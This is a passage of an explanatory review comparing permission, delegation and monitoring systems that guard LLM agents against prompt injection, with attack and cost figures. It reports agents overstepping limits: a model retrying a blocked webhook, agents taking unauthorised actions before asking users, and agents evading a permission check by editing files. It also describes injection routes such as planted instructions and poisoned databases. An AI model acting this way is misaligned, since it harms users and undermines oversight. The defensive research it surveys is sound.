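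Suppose the lead agent follows this instruction and tries to create a subagent that may send text to the webhook as well as to the user's reply. The lead agent's own grant does not include the webhook, so the monitor rejects the new grant before the subagent starts work. If the subagent has a proper grant but reads the planted instruction itself and tries to use the webhook, the monitor blocks that too. In one test run, a model tried the webhook again after the monitor had refused it, and the monitor refused again.

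Cancelling a grant also cancels every grant made from it. Tran-Truong and colleagues tested five cases in which a subagent tried to finish its work after the task had been cancelled. A simple list of approved destinations let all five through, and DelegateGuard stopped them all. But the grants have no field for amounts of money, so the invoice assistant would need a separate ledger to keep two subagents from each spending €500.

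In tests with a small open model, data leaked in 38 of 45 attacked runs without DelegateGuard and in 9 of 45 with it. The system also completed all 45 harmless tasks. All nine leaks went through public comments on code, which the task required the agent to post. Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that a monitor cannot prevent such leaks if it ignores what messages contain, because it cannot distinguish a harmless comment from one with a secret. In a related test, a monitor that searched messages for the secret stopped every leak, but it blocked so much legitimate work that the agents completed only 20% of their tasks.

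CAPMAS, by Veski, Guerraoui and Froelicher (2026), keeps the grant in a macaroon, a token that any holder can narrow. A central identity service turns the user's request into a list of permissions and issues the token. Each agent must then state which permissions it is passing on, and the service that carries out the action has the identity service check the token. Only permissions that appear in every statement count, so an agent that omits one by mistake causes a refusal.

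A permission can still be broader than the request. To calculate a team's average salary, an agent may need to read individual salary records, and the same permission would let it look up the chief executive's pay. For its last check, CAPMAS relies on a language model to notice that such a lookup doesn't fit the request, with the usual risk that text in the token influences the model's judgment.

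### What the checks cost

Checking an action against a grant takes almost no time. The main drawbacks are that the system blocks some work it should allow and that some designs need extra model calls.

| System | Where the grant is stored | Who can enlarge it | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | a program written from the request, plus security policies | the user, with a new request | 21.6 points fewer completed tasks |
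| Progent | a list of rules outside the agent | whoever approves expansions | little or no loss of completed tasks |
| CAPMAS | a token from the identity service | the identity service, for a new request | under a second of a 10.8-second request for everything except model calls |
| DelegateGuard | the monitor's table | the trusted component that issues the first grant | 1–2 microseconds per check, no harmless tasks lost |
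| SEAgent | labels and policies | developers, and the user when prompted | correct tool calls down from 73.0% to 68.3% with memory on |

These overhead figures come from different tasks and models, so they cannot be used to rank the systems. DelegateGuard's figures, for example, come from five simple workflows, each with one legitimate destination, while CaMeL's come from tasks in which the agent often could not know every step in advance. SEAgent's memory component also raised token use on short tasks, from about 3,600 to 4,800 tokens per task when one tool was needed.

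The results for Progent, CAPMAS, DelegateGuard and SEAgent all come from the systems' own designers. Others have done some testing of CaMeL, but Ji and colleagues' front-door attack covers only one scenario, and they were promoting a rival system. Peters-Gill and colleagues measured CaMeL on newer models and more tasks, but their paper shares an author with the original, and they ran CaMeL without any security policies.

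Outside testing can reveal weaknesses that designers miss, because designers tend to test the attack routes their design was meant to close. Ji and colleagues also tested IsolateGPT, an earlier design that isolates an agent's tools from one another. On one benchmark, it stopped every attack that arrived through a tool's output. When the researchers put the planted text in a database that its planning model consulted, 43% to 55% of attacks succeeded.

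### Turning a request into a grant

Software can enforce a grant exactly, but someone has to write the grant first. People rarely write one for each task, so most of these systems have a model write it.

Veski and colleagues measured how well this works in CAPMAS. It uses a small model that compares the wording of a request with a description of every available permission and grants the closest matches, up to a maximum that the administrator sets. These are the results for a dataset with 1,217 permissions, in which no request needed more than three:

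| Maximum granted | Requests with every needed permission | Requests with none of them | Granted permissions not needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 67.7% | 7.0% | 40.2% |
| 10 | 90.9% | 2.1% | 75.6% |
| 20 | 93.9% | 1.2% | 86.9% |
| 60 | 96.9% | 0.3% | 95.4% |

With a maximum of ten permissions, one request in eleven lacked something it needed, and about three-quarters of the permissions granted were unnecessary. This is still far better than granting all 1,217. Veski and colleagues expect agents to remove the excess as they delegate, but in MasDrift, a model that narrowed permissions at each handoff often removed ones that later agents needed. The figures also give every unneeded permission equal weight, although permission to make payments is much more dangerous than permission to read a calendar.

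A language model that read the descriptions and chose the permissions itself did worse, finding every needed permission for 37.4% of requests and none for 53.0%. Veski and colleagues tried only one such model, an open one from OpenAI, and a stronger model might do better. CAPMAS did less well with permissions it had not seen in training, finding every needed permission for 83.5% of requests.

Tran-Truong and colleagues tested the effect of such mistakes on DelegateGuard's prototype, which takes its first grant from a template for each kind of task. They introduced errors into the templates and left the monitor unchanged. Adding an external webhook to a template "for convenience" let 30 of 45 attacks through, and leaving out the permission to send data blocked all 45 harmless tasks. The second kind of error is easier to notice, for the reason Saltzer and Schroeder gave.

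Progent's results depended moderately on which model wrote the rules. The success rate of attacks on AgentDojo stayed below 5% with every model Shi and colleagues tried, and was 1% with the best. On the other benchmark, most successful attacks used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of the tools the task needed. Rules written by hand stopped all of these attacks, but the people who wrote the rules had additional knowledge about the tools.

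Ambiguous requests are harder still. Tallam cites a test of deliberately ambiguous scenarios in which Claude Code's permission check missed 81% of the cases it should have caught. About 37% of the actions that changed something never reached the check, because the agent made the change by editing a file. The miss rate is probably lower for everyday requests. Tallam also describes PAuth, by Sharma and colleagues, which works out the expected tool calls from a task description. It completed every harmless task and warned of every attack, which may mean that those descriptions left little to interpret.

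A better model cannot fully solve this problem, because two careful people could write different grants of permission from "get these invoices off my desk by Friday". A system can start with the narrower reading and ask the employee for more permission when the work needs it.

### Whether people read approval requests

Shi and colleagues found that only 6% of Progent's updates on AgentDojo were expansions. Tallam reports that AITH, a protocol for delegating authority to agents, sent a similar share of actions, 6.1%, to a person for a decision. It let 79.5% proceed without human review and blocked 14.4%. At these rates an employee could plausibly consider each request, but neither figure measures whether employees would.

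When Shi and colleagues had a person review the initial rules and every expansion, no attack on AgentDojo succeeded. But they assumed a user with strong security awareness, who would never let an agent send money to arbitrary recipients and would refuse to add a malicious address. The result shows what a careful reviewer can prevent, but it isn't evidence of how well an employee rushing through dozens of invoices would do.

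The direct evidence about real reviewers is weak. Users of coding agents accept most permission prompts. They could be approving out of habit, but they would also accept most prompts if they read every one, because most requests are legitimate. A better experiment would mix a few harmful requests into people's ordinary work and count how many they refused. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a report for the Australian government, lists ways that teams of agents may fail, including human oversight becoming overloaded before anyone can intervene.

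Advocates of approval reply that people would pay more attention to fewer, better-timed requests. Suppose an assistant proposes 200 changes to its permissions in a week, and one of them comes from a fraudster. An employee who reviews them all has to find one bad request in 200. If the system automatically applies changes that narrow permissions, and she reviews only the 6% that expand them, she has to find one in 12. The fraudulent request still reaches her, because a request for new authority is always an expansion. But an attack that stays within the assistant's existing permissions produces no request for her to review.

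A check outside the model makes it easier to ask the user before an unauthorised action happens. In AuthorizationBench, agents that overstepped and also contacted the user mostly asked after their first unauthorised action. Progent and SEAgent stop the action before asking, so the user's answer can still affect whether it goes ahead.

A request must also include the relevant facts. When a SEAgent policy calls for the user's decision, the prompt shows the route the information took and briefly explains the risk, and the action stays blocked unless she allows it. In the front-door case, a useful prompt would show that the ID came from a message that guests can write. This should help more than just "allow door access?", but Ji and colleagues did not test the prompts on people.

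### Temporary and emergency access

SEAgent's prompt lets the user allow an action once or always allow the same pattern. The second choice adds a permanent exception that takes priority over the existing policies. The user no longer has to answer the same question repeatedly, but one careless click expands what the system may do in every later task.

A temporary grant limits the harm from such a mistake. Dantuluri and Sundi built a program that issues a new token at each handoff. The token covers only the subtask, expires soon and works only for the subagent that received it. In 2,000 simulated handoffs, a compromised subagent could carry out 1.5 actions on average, compared with all 8,100 when agents passed on a general login. Someone who stole a token could still use it if they could pose as the subagent. Short lifetimes also disrupt long jobs, because a grant that expires halfway through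 either stops the work or produces another request for the user to approve.

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) proposes to avoid some approval requests by automatically relaxing or tightening enforcement according to risk, but it gives no test results for this proposal. A company could reasonably decide in advance that its assistant needs no approval for low-risk steps, as it would set any other default. Letting the system estimate the risk from the documents it is processing would be less safe, because a fraudster could write an invoice that looked routine.

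None of the tests covered emergencies. Hospitals offer a useful model for these. Many hospital record systems have "break-glass" access, which lets a doctor open the file of a patient who is not hers if she gives a reason. The system records what she did, and somebody reviews it later. The hospital grants this access in advance, on those conditions, because a patient could die while the doctor waits for approval.

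Suppose the electricity supplier will cut off the company's office tonight unless it receives €700, and nobody who can raise the assistant's €500 limit is available. The company could have named a deputy who may issue an emergency grant in such cases. The grant would cover one invoice and one bank account and last an hour, and the finance director would be notified immediately. The assistant should not be able to issue the grant itself, because anyone can write an invoice that describes an emergency. The company should also cap the amount in advance instead of relying, as the hospital does, on a later review.
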